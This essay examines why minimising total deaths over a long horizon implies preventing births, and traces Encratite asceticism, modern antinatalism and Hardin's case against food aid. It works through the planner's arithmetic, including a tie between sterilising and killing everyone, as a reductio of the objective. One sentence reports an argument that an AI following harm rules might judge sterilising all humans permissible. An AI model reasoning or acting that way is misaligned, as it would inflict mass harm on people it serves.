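# Why minimising deaths over a long horizon recommends preventing births

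## Why every birth adds a death to the count

Public health agencies, aid organisations and governments often judge a policy by how many deaths follow from it. The number is easy to understand and to compare between countries, and every death counts equally. Over a few months or years, a lower number usually means that something has gone well. Over a century or more, this is no longer a reliable guide. Everyone who is born eventually dies, so the total number of future deaths depends on how many people are alive now and how many will be born. A planner whose only goal is to minimise that total should prevent births or, equally, end humanity early.

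The problem belongs partly to the theory of measurement and partly to population ethics, the study of how to judge outcomes that differ in who exists and how many people exist. The recommendation to prevent births resembles antinatalism, the view that bringing people into existence is wrong or always bad on balance. But antinatalists usually argue from suffering, or from the fact that nobody can consent to being born, whereas this recommendation follows from counting deaths alone.

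The argument seems to have no canonical statement in the academic literature. The closest is in *How not to count the health benefits of family planning*, where Zionts and Millum (2021), two bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, criticised a method that credits contraception with preventing the deaths of children. They noted that fewer births mean fewer deaths "because those who are never born cannot die". They meant deaths in childhood, but the same reasoning covers deaths at every age, and the rest of the argument is arithmetic on published population figures.

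### Preventing a death and postponing one

The *plain death count* is the total number of deaths in a period, each counted as one regardless of age, cause or date. The *horizon* is the length of that period.

Two different kinds of event can lower the count. One is what people ordinarily call a *life saved*, in which death is postponed for a person who exists or will exist anyway. For example, a nurse treats a child for malaria, and the child lives to eighty instead of dying some seventy-five years earlier. The other is a *death averted by non-existence*. If a couple decides against having a child, the person they would have had never lives and so never dies.

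In *Early Death*, a 1976 article on mortality in the United States, the policy scholar James Vaupel objected to talk of saving lives because "lives are never saved; they are prolonged". He argued that a public programme can change when people die but not whether they die. Vaupel wanted policymakers to pay more attention to deaths before the age of 65, but his argument implies that postponing an existing person's death lowers the total count only if it moves the death past the end of the horizon.

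The United Nations report *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026) projects that, on current trends, 27.3 million children under five will die before 2030. If every country reached the average death rates of high-income countries, the figure would be 9.9 million. A planner who counts deaths up to 2030 would credit that improvement with 17.4 million fewer deaths, but one who counts with no end date would credit it with none, because those children would all die eventually, most of them in old age. If their parents had never conceived them, the count with no end date would fall by 17.4 million.

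### The identity

Take the whole world, so that migration drops out, and a period that runs from today to some later date T. Everyone who is alive at any moment of that period was either alive at the start or born during it. The number of people who pass through the period is therefore the starting population plus the births. At T each of them is either alive or dead. Subtract those still alive and the deaths remain:

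deaths up to T = people alive at the start + births up to T − people alive at T

In symbols, D = P₀ + B − P_T. This accounting identity holds for any closed population, where people enter only by birth and leave only by death. It doesn't depend on a theory of mortality or on ethics.

*How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), since updated with UN figures for 2025, reports 132 million births and 63 million deaths that year, a net increase of 69 million people. *World population* (StatisticsTimes, 2026), which republishes UN data, gives a population of 8.232 billion in 2025 and 8.301 billion on 1 July 2026, also an increase of 69 million. This agreement is expected, because demographers use births and deaths to estimate population.

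StatisticsTimes (2025) lists births and deaths for every year to 2100 from *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the current edition of the UN Population Division's projections. From 2026 to 2100, these total 9.43 billion births and 7.53 billion deaths. The world began 2026 with about 8.27 billion people, so adding the births and subtracting the deaths gives 10.17 billion alive at the end of 2100. This fits the figure of around 10.2 billion that the United Nations (2024) announced with the projections.

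Now push T so far into the future that everyone has died. The last term becomes zero:

total deaths = people alive at the start + births

Suppose, to keep the numbers finite, that births stop at the end of 2100. The 10.17 billion people alive then die over the following century or so, bringing total deaths from 2026 onwards to 17.70 billion, one for each of the 8.27 billion people alive at the start and the 9.43 billion born later. Better medicine, safer roads and fewer wars would change when those deaths happen, but not the total, unless they also changed the number of births. With no births after the start of 2026, the total would have been 8.27 billion.

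The first term is fixed by the past, so a planner can change only the second. The table of yearly deaths shows births adding to deaths decades later. Births peaked at 146 million in 2012. Without assuming any catastrophe, the UN expects yearly deaths to almost double, from 63 million in 2025 to 123 million in 2100, as the large generations already born grow old.

### What one birth costs

The *penalty per birth* is the expected penalty for one additional birth under a given objective, ignoring the birth's effects on other people. Under the plain death count, it equals the probability that the newborn dies before the horizon ends.

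For a horizon of five years, the official under-five mortality rate measures this directly. UNICEF's *Looking ahead* defines it as the probability of dying between birth and exactly five years of age. Sharrow and colleagues estimate that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, which is about 3.7% of that year's 132.4 million births. That ratio is a little rough, because the children who died in 2024 had been born over several years. The world life table for 2026 that the statistics site GeoRank takes from the UN gives 3.5%. So a planner who looks five years ahead would count each birth as adding about 0.035 deaths. The same life table gives the figures for longer horizons.

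| Years counted after the birth | Cost per birth, in deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 0.109 |
| 60 | 0.169 |
| 70 | 0.290 |
| 80 | 0.510 |
| 90 | 0.817 |
| 100 | about 0.99 |
| No limit | 1 |

The number of deaths each birth is expected to add rises slowly for the first 50 years, then steeply between ages 60 and 90. This kind of life table applies one year's death rates to a whole hypothetical lifetime. If death rates keep falling, children born in 2026 will be less likely to die at each age than the table implies, but the last row will stay the same.

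Sharrow and colleagues report that under-five mortality in the country with the highest rate is 57 times that in the country with the lowest. Someone minimising deaths over five years would therefore most want to prevent births in the poorest places, where children are most likely to die young. Over a full lifetime, the place of birth makes no difference to the count, because a birth adds exactly one death whether it happens in Norway or Niger.

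A fixed end date also rewards planners for delaying births. If the count closes at the end of 2100, then at 2026 death rates a child born at the start of 2026 has about a 39% chance of dying before it closes, and a child born at the start of 2096 has a 3.5% chance. Of the 9.43 billion people whom the UN expects to be born between those years, only about one in nine would have died by the closing date, and the rest would die after the count closed. Governments that plan five years ahead, and renew the plan every year, have a similar problem. They count only 0.035 of a death for each birth they consider. By the time their later plans cover the rest, the person exists, and nobody can do more than postpone the death.

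### Sterilisation and killing come out equal

Future births could fall to zero in many ways. At one extreme, every person on Earth becomes sterile today and otherwise lives out a normal life. At the other, someone kills everyone today.

The identity gives both plans the same score. Births and the final population are zero in each, so total deaths equal the number of people alive at the start, about 8.3 billion in the middle of 2026 (or 8.2 billion with the UN's 2025 population). The formula has no term for the date or manner of a death, so the decades of life that separate the two plans do not affect the score. A woman murdered at twenty adds one to the total, as does a woman who dies in her sleep at ninety-five.

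This tie holds only if sterilisation works perfectly and at once, and even an instantaneous sterilisation would fall short, because some women are already pregnant. At current rates roughly 99 million children would be born over the following nine months, and each of them would eventually add a death. Every year of delay adds about 132 million more. If the procedure failed for enough people to let 1% of births continue, the extra would be about 1.3 million a year at first, and those children could have children of their own. Killing everyone today forestalls all of these births. A planner with the plain count as sole objective would therefore prefer killing whenever sterilisation looked slow or unreliable. (The preference depends on the killing being complete. A massacre that left enough survivors to rebuild the population would have no such advantage.)

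Killing everyone at the start of 2026 would lead to fewer deaths than carrying on only if deaths are counted past about 2106. It would have caused 8.27 billion deaths, while the UN projection has 0.33 billion from 2026 to 2030 and 7.53 billion by the end of 2100. Deaths would then be running at 123 million a year, so the two totals meet around 2106. Preventing births reduces the expected count over a much shorter horizon, because each birth adds to expected deaths within its first year.

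### Discounting later deaths

An obvious reply is that a death next week is worse than a death in fifty years. Economists usually express this preference with a discount rate. At a rate of r a year, a death t years from now counts as 1/(1 + r)^t of a death today.

At 3% a year, a death 73 years away counts as 1/1.03^73, or 0.116, of a present death. (Discounting continuously instead of once a year gives 0.112.) World life expectancy at birth in 2026 is close to 73 years, so as a first estimate, each birth adds a little over a tenth of a present death. That is too low because people die at different ages, and a death in infancy, which is barely discounted, raises the average by far more than a death at ninety lowers it. Using the ages at death in the UN life table raises the estimate to about 0.15. Deaths before the age of five, which happen to 3.5% of newborns, make up more than a fifth of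 that.

A higher discount rate further reduces what each birth adds to the death count, though by less than the simple formula implies. At 5%, a death at exactly 73 counts as 0.028, but with the real spread of ages at death, a birth still adds about 0.07. No discount rate that anyone would seriously use removes deaths in the first few weeks of life from the count.

Discounting breaks the tie between the two extreme plans in favour of letting people live, at any positive discount rate. According to GeoRank's figures, a thirty-year-old has 48 years left on average. At a 3% rate, a death 48 years away counts as 0.24, compared with 1 for killing her today.

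Whether discounting also favours ordinary life, with births continuing, depends on the discount rate. For a crude calculation, we can assume that each of the 8.3 billion people alive has 48 years left, and that 132 million births a year continue for ever at 2026 death rates. In billions of present deaths, the three plans score as follows.

| Plan | No discounting | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
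| Everyone sterile, nobody killed | 8.3 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Everyone killed today | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Life and births continue | no limit | 11.7 | 2.7 |

At a 3% discount rate, carrying on is far better than killing everyone, and much better data on the ages of the living would not change that. At 1% the order reverses, because the discounted deaths of future generations alone add up to 6.5 billion. Universal sterility ranks first at both rates. A high enough rate removes the case for killing, but raising the rate only weakens the case against births and never removes it.

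It is also unclear what would justify a rate of 3% here. The usual reasons for discounting concern money, which can earn interest, and do not carry over easily to deaths. Vaupel calculated one version of his losses with future years of life discounted at 5%, but added that discounting might be appropriate for some purposes and not for others. A planner who discounts deaths at 3% simply because they are far off has to accept that a child's death in 2126 matters about a twentieth as much as a child's death today.

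### The general condition

Discounting is one instance of a wider pattern. Suppose an objective gives each death a penalty that is never negative but may depend on the person's age, the cause, the date or anything else, and gives no credit for being alive. An additional person then contributes to the score only by dying. Their expected contribution is minus the average penalty over all the ways they might die, so it can be zero but never positive.

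So under any such objective an extra birth never scores above zero in itself, and it scores zero only if no death the person might die carries a penalty. Different weights cannot make the score positive, though counting only deaths below a certain age, or only those from certain causes, may greatly reduce the penalty.

Zionts and Millum reached the same conclusion by examining analyses of family planning. These analyses gave a negative value to a life that ends in early childhood and, at best, no value to a long and healthy one. Because every newborn has some chance of dying very early, they argued, the expected value of a birth must be negative, even if millions of the people born went on to flourish. They called the resulting position "functionally antinatalist" and thought it unlikely that the analysts had intended it. The position follows from how the analyses value lives, even if nobody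 involved believes that birth is bad.

All this concerns a birth taken by itself, and births have effects on other people. A newborn may become a surgeon, or may just look after elderly parents and pay the taxes that keep a hospital open. With a limited horizon the plain count can register such help. Over twenty years a birth costs 0.048 of a death, so births would pay for themselves if one in every twenty-one of them led to somebody else's death falling after the horizon instead of before it. (Children under twenty are admittedly not well placed to bring this about.)

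Discounting also allows help of this kind to offset the death that a birth adds. Suppose a person's birth adds 0.15 to the discounted count of deaths, at a rate of 3% a year, and at the age of twenty-five that person saves someone who would otherwise have died that day. If the other person lives for about thirteen more years, the delay fully offsets the 0.15. If they live longer than that, the birth lowers the discounted count overall.

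With an unlimited horizon and no discounting, the surgeon's birth can't lower the total by saving patients, because they all die later and each still adds one death. Total deaths equal the starting population plus all births, whatever people do for one another, so a birth that adds centuries of life to other people counts the same as one that adds none. It may well count as worse once indirect effects are included, since the surgeon and some of the patients may have children.

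### What the argument assumes

The strong version of the result, in which every birth adds exactly one death, rests on several assumptions. Everyone must die eventually, including people who might one day stop ageing. The planner must count each death as one and give no weight to anything else, such as years lived, the survival of humanity or a separate rule against killing. The planner must also count deaths however far in the future they occur. Births must stop at some time, because if they continue for ever the total is unlimited and the formula cannot rank one endless future above another. A planner could get around this by comparing running totals at each date, and would still end up favouring the future with fewer births. Finally, the count covers only people who are born alive. Including stillbirths or abortions would raise the average number of deaths per pregnancy.

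Of these assumptions, the identity is beyond dispute, and the claim that everyone dies has no known exceptions. The weakest is that only deaths count, which very few people would accept once they saw what it implies. People in policy discussions usually make this assumption without noticing, when they take a measure that works well for comparing two hospitals over a year and apply it to a century, or to a decision about how many people there will be.

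The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion, but its validity is no reason to accept the premises. Most people will trust their judgment that killing everyone is worse than letting everyone live out their lives more than they trust any theory about measuring harm. For them, the tie at 8.3 billion deaths is evidence that the plain death count is not a complete objective. Zionts and Millum reasoned similarly. They described antinatalism as a controversial minority position and concluded that analysts who do not hold it need a different method. Other people have accepted the premises and acted on the conclusion, including second-century Christians who gave up having children so that death would end.

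## The Encratites: giving up children to end death

Towards the end of the second century, the Christian teacher Clement of Alexandria set out to refute fellow believers who refused to marry or have children. In *Stromateis* (a miscellany whose third book John Ferguson translated in 1991), he reports that they would not bring more wretched people into the world "to provide fodder for death". They supported this with a conversation from a gospel now lost. Salome, one of the women who followed Jesus, asks him how long death will keep its power, and he answers, "As long as you women bear children."

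This seems to be the earliest recorded case of people refusing to have children because whoever is born must die.

### Who they were, and who says so

Clement does not name these people when he discusses the saying, but they fit the description of the Encratites, whose name comes from the Greek word for self-control. *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (Häyry and Sukenick, 2024), a history and defence of antinatalism by a philosopher and an activist, quotes another hostile churchman, Hippolytus of Rome. He wrote that the Encratites ate no meat, drank only water, forbade marriage and were so proud of all this that they resembled Cynics more than Christians. The comparison was partly apt, because a first-century Cynic text that circulated under the name of Diogenes also advised against marriage and children. According to the text, human extinction would deserve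 no more grief than the end of flies and wasps.

Both witnesses were enemies, and Clement is more reliable on what his rivals wrote than on how they behaved. Earlier in the same book he attacks the followers of Carpocrates, who thought that wives should be held in common, and repeats a rumour that they put out the lamps after dinner and had sex in the dark. Ferguson points out that critics of Christianity made the same charge against ordinary Christians. Clement's stories about his rivals' behaviour therefore deserve little weight. His reports of their texts are better supported, since he quotes a Carpocratian book at length and says that he owns the author's writings.

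The conversation with Salome comes from the Gospel of the Egyptians. According to the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman, most scholars date it to around the middle of the second century, and only Clement quotes it, six times in all. (A text of the same name from Nag Hammadi is a different work.) James (1924) collected the fragments in *Gospel of the Egyptians*. In one of them, Clement concedes that a saying is missing from the four accepted gospels. Yet he never calls the book a forgery. Ehrman thinks Clement accepted it as an authority and objected only to people who took it literally. Clement is unlikely to have invented a line that caused him so much trouble.

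Ehrman also thinks the ascetic reading of the fragments is the plainest, and that the gospel's author meant to discourage sex and childbearing. If so, Clement's opponents understood the book better than he did.

### The ascetics' reasoning

Clement gives his opponents' conclusions and favourite quotations but no connected argument. Put together, they suggest these steps:

1. Everyone who is born will die.
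2. Death will therefore keep its power for as long as women bear children.
3. Christ came to end that power. (The ascetics cited another saying, "I am come to destroy the works of the female", where the works are birth and decay.)
4. Christians should help to complete what Christ came to do.
5. So Christians should not have children.

The first two steps use the same arithmetic as the plain death count, but the goal is slightly different. Salome asks how long death will last, whereas a planner who counts deaths asks how many there will be. For a single couple the difference is large. Each child they decide against means one fewer death, whatever other people do, but it brings the end of death no nearer unless everyone else stops having children too, and most people in the second century did not intend to. The phrase "fodder for death" fits the count better, because each child adds one death.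 The ascetics probably did not separate ending death from reducing the number of deaths.

They also had motives largely unrelated to death. Clement reports that some called sexual intercourse polluted, and that some believed the devil had instituted marriage. Others rejected marriage because they claimed to have already attained the resurrection, after which people do not marry. Still others wanted to imitate Jesus, who was single. Clement may be combining several groups. Even the "fodder for death" passage calls the future children wretches, so the misery of their lives was part of the complaint. Clement accuses his opponents of arrogance and hatred of the flesh, but he does not say that they wanted anyone killed.

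### Clement's replies

Clement's main reply is that Jesus was describing the course of nature, in which death follows birth, and that this does not make life evil or the creation rotten. He accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, at least as the ascetics understood it. Similarly, a fire officer can say that some houses will burn down as long as people build them, without wanting people to stop building. Clement adds that if a woman is the cause of death because she gives birth, then "for the same reason" she is the cause of life. A plain death count includes the deaths that follow from births but leaves out the lives.

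Clement also argued that if Christ had come to abolish physical birth and decay, the world should have changed, and it had not. Since he would not accept that Christ had spoken falsely, he took "the works of the female" to mean the works of desire, such as greed, ambition and gluttony. Death then means the death of the soul through sin, which lasts as long as desire does. This reading is strained, and the ascetics could have answered that Christ had begun a task which his followers had yet to finish. Clement's first reply does not depend on this reading, because even if the gospel's author did want births to stop, readers can still ask whether ending death is worth ending human life.

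Clement also accused his opponents of cutting the quotation short. Salome goes on to ask about her own childlessness, and Jesus tells her to eat every plant except the bitter one. (In Ferguson's version she asks whether she would have done better never to have had a child, but in James's and Ehrman's she says that she has done well not to.) Clement concluded that marriage and celibacy are matters of choice, and that nobody willing to bring up children should think marriage a sin. But an ascetic could just as easily have taken the bitter plant to mean childbearing.

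The reply that changes the argument most is in *Excerpts from Theodotus*, which says that Jesus was not disparaging birth, because believers cannot be saved without it. The work is Clement's notebook of passages from Theodotus, a follower of Valentinus, whose school approved of marriage, so the idea may be Theodotus's rather than Clement's. Clement's own beliefs support it either way. In *Stromateis* he wrote that the purpose of birth is learning and knowledge, and that the purpose of death is restoration. On this view, a death that leads to resurrection is not a final loss.

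A plain death count leaves out the value of salvation. Suppose that salvation has value s, that a child has probability p of being saved, and that a death has disvalue d. A birth then contributes ps − d, which is positive whenever the expected value of salvation exceeds the disvalue of the death. If the reward is eternal, even a small chance of it may make the sum positive.

The same theology can make births risky. Clement described Eve as the mother of both the righteous and the unrighteous. If those who are not saved suffer a penalty h, a birth's contribution becomes ps − (1 − p)h − d, which may be negative. Belief in an afterlife therefore removes the automatic case against births, but it does not guarantee a case for them.

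Belief in resurrection did not divide the two sides either. Clement told the ascetics who claimed to have risen already that they should then give up eating and drinking as well. One reason he gave for Jesus having no duty to produce children was that Jesus lives for ever. This implies that other people need children because they die, whereas the ascetics took mortality as a reason to stop having them.

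### Death as one reason among several

The Syrian poet al-Ma'arri reached the same conclusion as the ascetics in the eleventh century, without sharing their religion. Häyry and Sukenick quote his advice: "Refrain from procreation, for its consequence is death." He thought the prophets' statements were fabrications, so an appeal to salvation would not have persuaded him. He also believed that by never having children he had spared them misery.

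David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist philosopher today, treats death as one of several harms in life. *Imposing a Lifestyle* (Häyry and Sukenick, 2023) summarises his view that human lives have no redeeming meaning and consist of dullness, disappointments and a usually gruelling death. Benatar also argues that there is an asymmetry between life's harms and its pleasures. A child who is born can suffer, but if the parents don't have one, nobody exists to miss the pleasures. The harms of a life therefore count against starting it, while its pleasures give no comparable reason to start it.

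Benatar's argument has the same structure as an objective that penalises deaths and gives no credit for being alive, except that his penalty covers everything bad in a life. If people stopped dying, someone who only counts deaths would have no objection to births, but Benatar would still object because of the dullness and disappointments in life.

Many people reject Benatar's view because they think their own lives are good. He calls this deluded happiness. Häyry and Sukenick, who are antinatalists themselves, concede that his argument persuades few people who do not already share his pessimism, and look for a different one.

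Their own argument relies even less on death. They hold that it is wrong, other things being equal, to cause severe pain, deep anguish or an irredeemable sense of helplessness. Prospective parents usually answer that their child will probably be fine. But that child may have children, and Häyry and Sukenick argue that a family line that continues for thousands of years is certain to produce somebody whose life is truly miserable.

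The chance of at least one such life also depends on the horizon. If every generation carries an independent 1% chance of one, the chance of at least one is 63% after 100 generations and 95% after 300. But even an endless future doesn't make such a life certain if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk started at 1% and better medicine and social reform halved it in each generation, the chance over the whole future would stay below 2%.

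### Opposing births without endorsing killing

If nobody has children, humanity dies out. Benatar accepts this as the best outcome overall, and Häyry has called voluntary extinction desirable. Neither view commits them to killing anyone. Some antinatalist video bloggers test such views by imagining a big red button that would make the whole world disappear. Häyry and Sukenick expect that a straightforward negative utilitarian, whose only goal is to minimise suffering, would probably press it. They report that many philosophers refuse to answer yes or no.

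Benatar's asymmetry gives one reason not to press the button. Someone who is killed loses the rest of a life they may badly want to keep, while a person who is never conceived loses nothing, so a reason to avoid starting lives is not automatically a reason to end them.

Another reason comes from the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a good and a bad outcome if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the bad outcome or use it to bring about the good one, and the good is in proportion to the bad. A couple who stay childless to spare a child suffering may foresee that humanity would end if everyone did the same, but unlike someone who presses the button, they don't use its end to achieve anything. Häyry and Sukenick doubt that the doctrine fits most antinatalists, because people who think future lives are bad have little reason to wish that extinction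 could be avoided.

The philosopher Julio Cabrera argues that parents break Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means, because they bring a child into a life they will inevitably control. On this view the duty not to have children holds whatever the consequences, and the same rule seems to forbid killing people to reduce births. Häyry prefers to let respect for autonomy limit the duty to reduce suffering, so that people may choose to stop having children but nobody may force them to. Sukenick thinks this does too little for wild animals, whose suffering would continue.

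All these positions depend on something other than a total, such as whether anyone exists who would lose by the choice, what the agent intends, or whether people consent. A planner who minimises deaths alone ignores these things, and so ranks sterilising everyone and killing everyone equally. Minimising suffering instead would not solve the problem because, as Häyry and Sukenick acknowledge, strict negative utilitarianism implies that all sentient life should ideally be eliminated.

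A rule against killing may still permit mass sterilisation. The philosopher D'Alessandro argued in 2024 that an AI system following moral rules against causing harm might regard the nonlethal sterilisation of all humans as permissible if the alternative was to help create countless new lives. He is concerned with the harm those lives would involve, not the number of deaths they would add.

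## Famine relief and the claim that lives saved now mean more deaths later

In the early 1970s, the agronomist Norman Borlaug, the UN Secretary-General and several American senators supported a World Food Bank, a common reserve of grain that any country could draw on in a famine. The American ecologist Garrett Hardin opposed it in *Lifeboat Ethics* (Hardin, 1974), a *Psychology Today* essay subtitled "the Case Against Helping the Poor". He argued that people saved by food aid go on to have children, so each later food shortage threatens more people than the last.

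Hardin's aim differed from that of a planner who minimises the plain death count, although his argument sounds like an appeal to that count and such a planner would also oppose much food aid. The difference matters because later evidence can refute Hardin's argument but not the planner's.

### The lifeboat and the ratchet

Hardin compared each rich country to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for ten more, surrounded by 100 swimmers. If the passengers take everyone in, the boat sinks and they all drown. If they take ten, they lose their safety margin and have to choose which ten. Hardin would admit nobody, and he conceded that many people would find this abhorrent.

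The argument about births is clearest in a version for biologists, *Living on a lifeboat* (Hardin, 1974):

1. A poor country's population grows beyond its carrying capacity, the number of people its land can support indefinitely.
2. A crop fails, people starve, and the population falls back to that number or below it.
3. The population grows again, and the cycle repeats.
4. If outsiders send food when the crop fails, the population doesn't fall, and its next round of growth starts from a higher level.
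5. Each later crop failure is a bigger emergency, until the whole system collapses.

Hardin likened the food to the pawl of a ratchet, the catch that lets a wheel turn in only one direction.

The claim that lives saved now mean more deaths later depends almost entirely on the forecast of continued growth. In a country of 20 million people where, without aid, a famine would kill a million every twenty years, aid that stopped all five famines in a century would save 5 million people from starvation. But Hardin put average population growth in poor countries at 2.5% a year, and at that rate 20 million people become 236 million in a century. A crash back to 20 million could then kill more than 200 million. If growth slows instead, and the country can then feed everyone, the aid has saved 5 million people and no crash follows.

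Hardin knew the usual reply, that birth rates fall as countries grow richer. He answered that two decades of foreign aid had produced no clear example of this, and that world population was growing by over 2% a year with "no signs of slackening".

### Hardin's aim was not fewer deaths

Neither essay proposes minimising total deaths. Hardin complained that saving lives in India lowered the quality of life for later generations, and he worried about clean beaches, forests and solitude as well as food. In another essay, on the website of The Garrett Hardin Society, he objected to giving human lives "a preemptive and supreme value", because he thought sharing food and energy according to need would end in poverty everywhere.

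Garrett Hardin came closer to counting lives in *An Ecolate View of the Human Predicament*, a talk he later developed into a book. He argued that game managers who cherish every animal let the herd ruin its pasture, which leaves fewer animals in the long run and causes more pain. His aim was more lives and less pain, though at that point he was speaking only of animals. His example was St Matthew Island, where people introduced 29 reindeer in 1944. There were 6,000 by 1963 and 42 by 1966.

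A planner who only wanted to minimise reindeer deaths would have little reason to regret the crash. In a herd of sustainable size, reindeer would have kept dying for centuries, whereas the 41 females and one male that remained, all in miserable condition, could add few more deaths. Likewise, a country with a steady population of 600 million, each living for sixty years, has 10 million deaths a year for as long as it lasts. Hardin wanted this outcome, but by a plain death count it is worse than an early collapse that leaves no survivors.

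Hardin shared the planner's long horizon. In *Ethical Implications of Carrying Capacity* (Hardin, 1977), he complained that economists who discount at commercial rates virtually write off the future. But his concern was how many people the land would support and how well they would live, so his case against food aid depends on the forecast being right.

### The arithmetic of one rescue

Simply counting deaths gives a reason against rescue that does not depend on overpopulation. Suppose a health worker saves a three-year-old girl from malaria. She will still die eventually, so if the count has no end date, saving her can change the total only through births, each of which adds a death.

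A woman saved from famine may have children. If we credit each parent with half of every child, and couples have two children who both survive, her rescue adds one person, and so one death, per generation. If the population doubles every generation, as it would in 28 years at Hardin's annual growth rate of 2.5%, her rescue adds two deaths in the first generation, four in the second and eight in the third. Even in a shrinking population, where couples average 1.6 children, her rescue adds 0.8 deaths in the first generation, 0.64 in the second and so on, eventually totalling four.

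If she had died, her parents might have had another child. If so, her survival prevents that birth, and total deaths fall by one. Her descendants no longer add to total deaths, because they take the place of the descendants that sibling would have had.

Suppose parents forgo an average of f births for each child saved. If fertility then stays at replacement level, saving one child changes total deaths over n generations by n(1 − f) − f.

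| Births forgone per child saved | Change in deaths after one generation | After four generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +4 |
| 0.33 | +0.34 | +2.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 |

The rescue eventually raises total deaths if f is below 1, and permanently lowers them if f is 1 or more. In both cases, the only point in the rescue's favour is that it prevents a sibling's birth.

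### How child survival affects births

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, commissioned the economist David Roodman to review the evidence on f. His review, *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (2014), begins with the long-term trend. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell from 6.1 to 2.7, while the number of children each woman lost before age fifteen fell from 1.8 to 0.21. That is about two fewer births for each fewer child death. A comparison between countries in 1990 gives a ratio of four.

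These ratios don't measure the effect of saving a child. Causation also runs the other way, since women who have fewer children have fewer who can die. Schooling, higher incomes and better government may reduce both births and deaths.

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of child mortality on births by finding something that affects births only through child mortality. Schultz used calorie intake per person and estimated that more than five births were forgone for each child saved. Two other teams used how well a country's climate suits malaria (one also used other geographic features) and estimated two and three. Roodman distrusts all three results. For example, malarial countries are also poor, and poverty may itself raise fertility.

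Roodman gives more weight to studies that track which event follows which. Herzer, Strulik and Vollmer used a century of data from 20 mostly rich countries and found that a fall in the death rate was followed, over about a generation, by a fall in the birth rate 80% as large. Bhalotra and van Soest's results imply that families in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had between 0.37 and 0.52 extra births after each death of a newborn. Roodman thinks the figure could be half that, because families that lose newborns may also lose older children. Binka, Bawah and Hossain found no effect among 43,000 women in northern Ghana, where few couples limited their families, though their paper is an unfinished three-page draft.

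Part of the response is biological and occurs even where couples do not plan their families. Breastfeeding delays the return of fertility, so a mother whose baby dies can conceive again sooner. Hossain, Phillips and LeGrand followed 8,000 women in Bangladesh and found that a newborn's death multiplied the chance of another pregnancy in a given month by about 60, while the death of an older child multiplied it by about six.

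Roodman concludes from this evidence that f is close to 1 where women have about two children, and more like 0.33 or 0.5 in places such as Niger and Mali. It is rarely above 1. This reading seems reasonable, but it rests partly on judgment, because none of the studies was a randomised experiment. Some health programmes even raise births. When Sri Lanka nearly eradicated malaria in the late 1940s, women became more likely to have a baby in any given year, probably because healthier mothers lose fewer pregnancies.

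Later work has not settled the question. Wilde and colleagues reported in 2020 that births in sub-Saharan Africa rose for one to three years after insecticide-treated bed nets were distributed, then fell. ConservationBytes' *Keeping babies alive will lower population growth* (2023) describes a comparison of 64 low- and middle-income countries in which higher infant mortality went with higher fertility. This is only an association, and the reverse causation that worried Roodman could also produce it.

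In Gapminder's video *Will saving poor children lead to overpopulation?*, the best-known popular version of the optimistic view, the Swedish professor Hans Rosling argues that saving poor children helps to end population growth because parents who expect their children to survive choose to have fewer. But a couple who have five children and lose one raise as many to adulthood as a couple who have four and lose none, so the next generation is the same size. For child survival alone to slow growth, parents must forgo more than one birth for each child saved, which Roodman thinks is rare.

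Shelton (2014) argued the opposite in *Taking Exception. Reduced mortality leads to population growth*. He accepted that parents respond when more children survive, but called the response "too little and too late" to prevent substantial growth, and added that couples also need effective contraception. A comparison by the charity Giving What We Can supports his point about contraception. In 2010, about 76 of every 1,000 children in Ethiopia and 78 in Uganda died before the age of five, yet Ethiopian women were having 4.8 children on average and Ugandan women 6.2. Rosling is probably right that falling child mortality is part of why families become smaller, but Roodman estimates that it caused less than half of the decline in births since the 1950s.

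### What happened to the forecast

Hardin gave no date for the collapse, so nobody can prove that it will never come, but his shorter-term predictions have failed. He warned that at its growth rate at the time, India would go from 600 million people to 1.2 billion by 2001, but the census that year counted 1.03 billion. World population growth, which showed no signs of slowing in 1974, has since fallen to about 0.8% a year. Hardin claimed that growth would go on unchecked as long as food aid continued, but birth rates fell across most of the developing world while aid continued and far more children survived. How much of this the aid caused is uncertain, but it contradicts his claim either way.

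Hardin's best case was the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where a famine in the early 1970s killed an estimated 100,000 people. He reprinted a report from the journal *Science* by Nicholas Wade, who wrote that by 1970 the land was carrying a third more people and twice as many animals as forty years earlier. Wade blamed Western medicine for some of the increase. He also blamed cash crops, which pushed food farming onto poor soil, and deep wells paid for by foreign donors, which let the herds outgrow their pasture. One fenced ranch, where cattle grazed a fifth of the land each year in rotation, stayed green through the drought, so the number of people was not the only problem.

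Niger, one of the countries in Wade's report, still fits part of Hardin's account. When Roodman wrote, its population had tripled since 1975, and his estimates imply that saving a child there adds to the population, at least for some decades. Roodman expects even countries like Niger to move to smaller families eventually. If they do, the growth will end without the crash that Hardin's conclusion depends on.

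### Letting people die for posterity

Even if Hardin's forecast had been sound, many people would reject his conclusion because those who starve are mostly not responsible for their country's grain reserves or its birth rate. Hardin replied that blame was "simply not relevant", and that what matters is how a food bank would work in practice. In *Lifeboat Ethics*, a blog post about teaching the essay, Mandle (2004) points out that Hardin almost immediately says that "slovenly rulers" would have no motive to save. Hardin could answer that he is describing incentives, since governments learn to store grain when nobody rescues them. But the rulers who need to learn this seldom go hungry in a famine, so the penalty falls on other people.

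Population growth can also be checked without famine. Kenya, which adopted a population policy early, saw births per woman fall from 7.6 to 5.0 between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, while in neighbouring Uganda they fell only from 7.1 to 6.7. Roodman thinks Kenya's family planning programme was probably part of the reason. Hardin complained that donors would not make aid conditional on an end to population growth, but donors can pay for both food and contraception without letting anyone starve.

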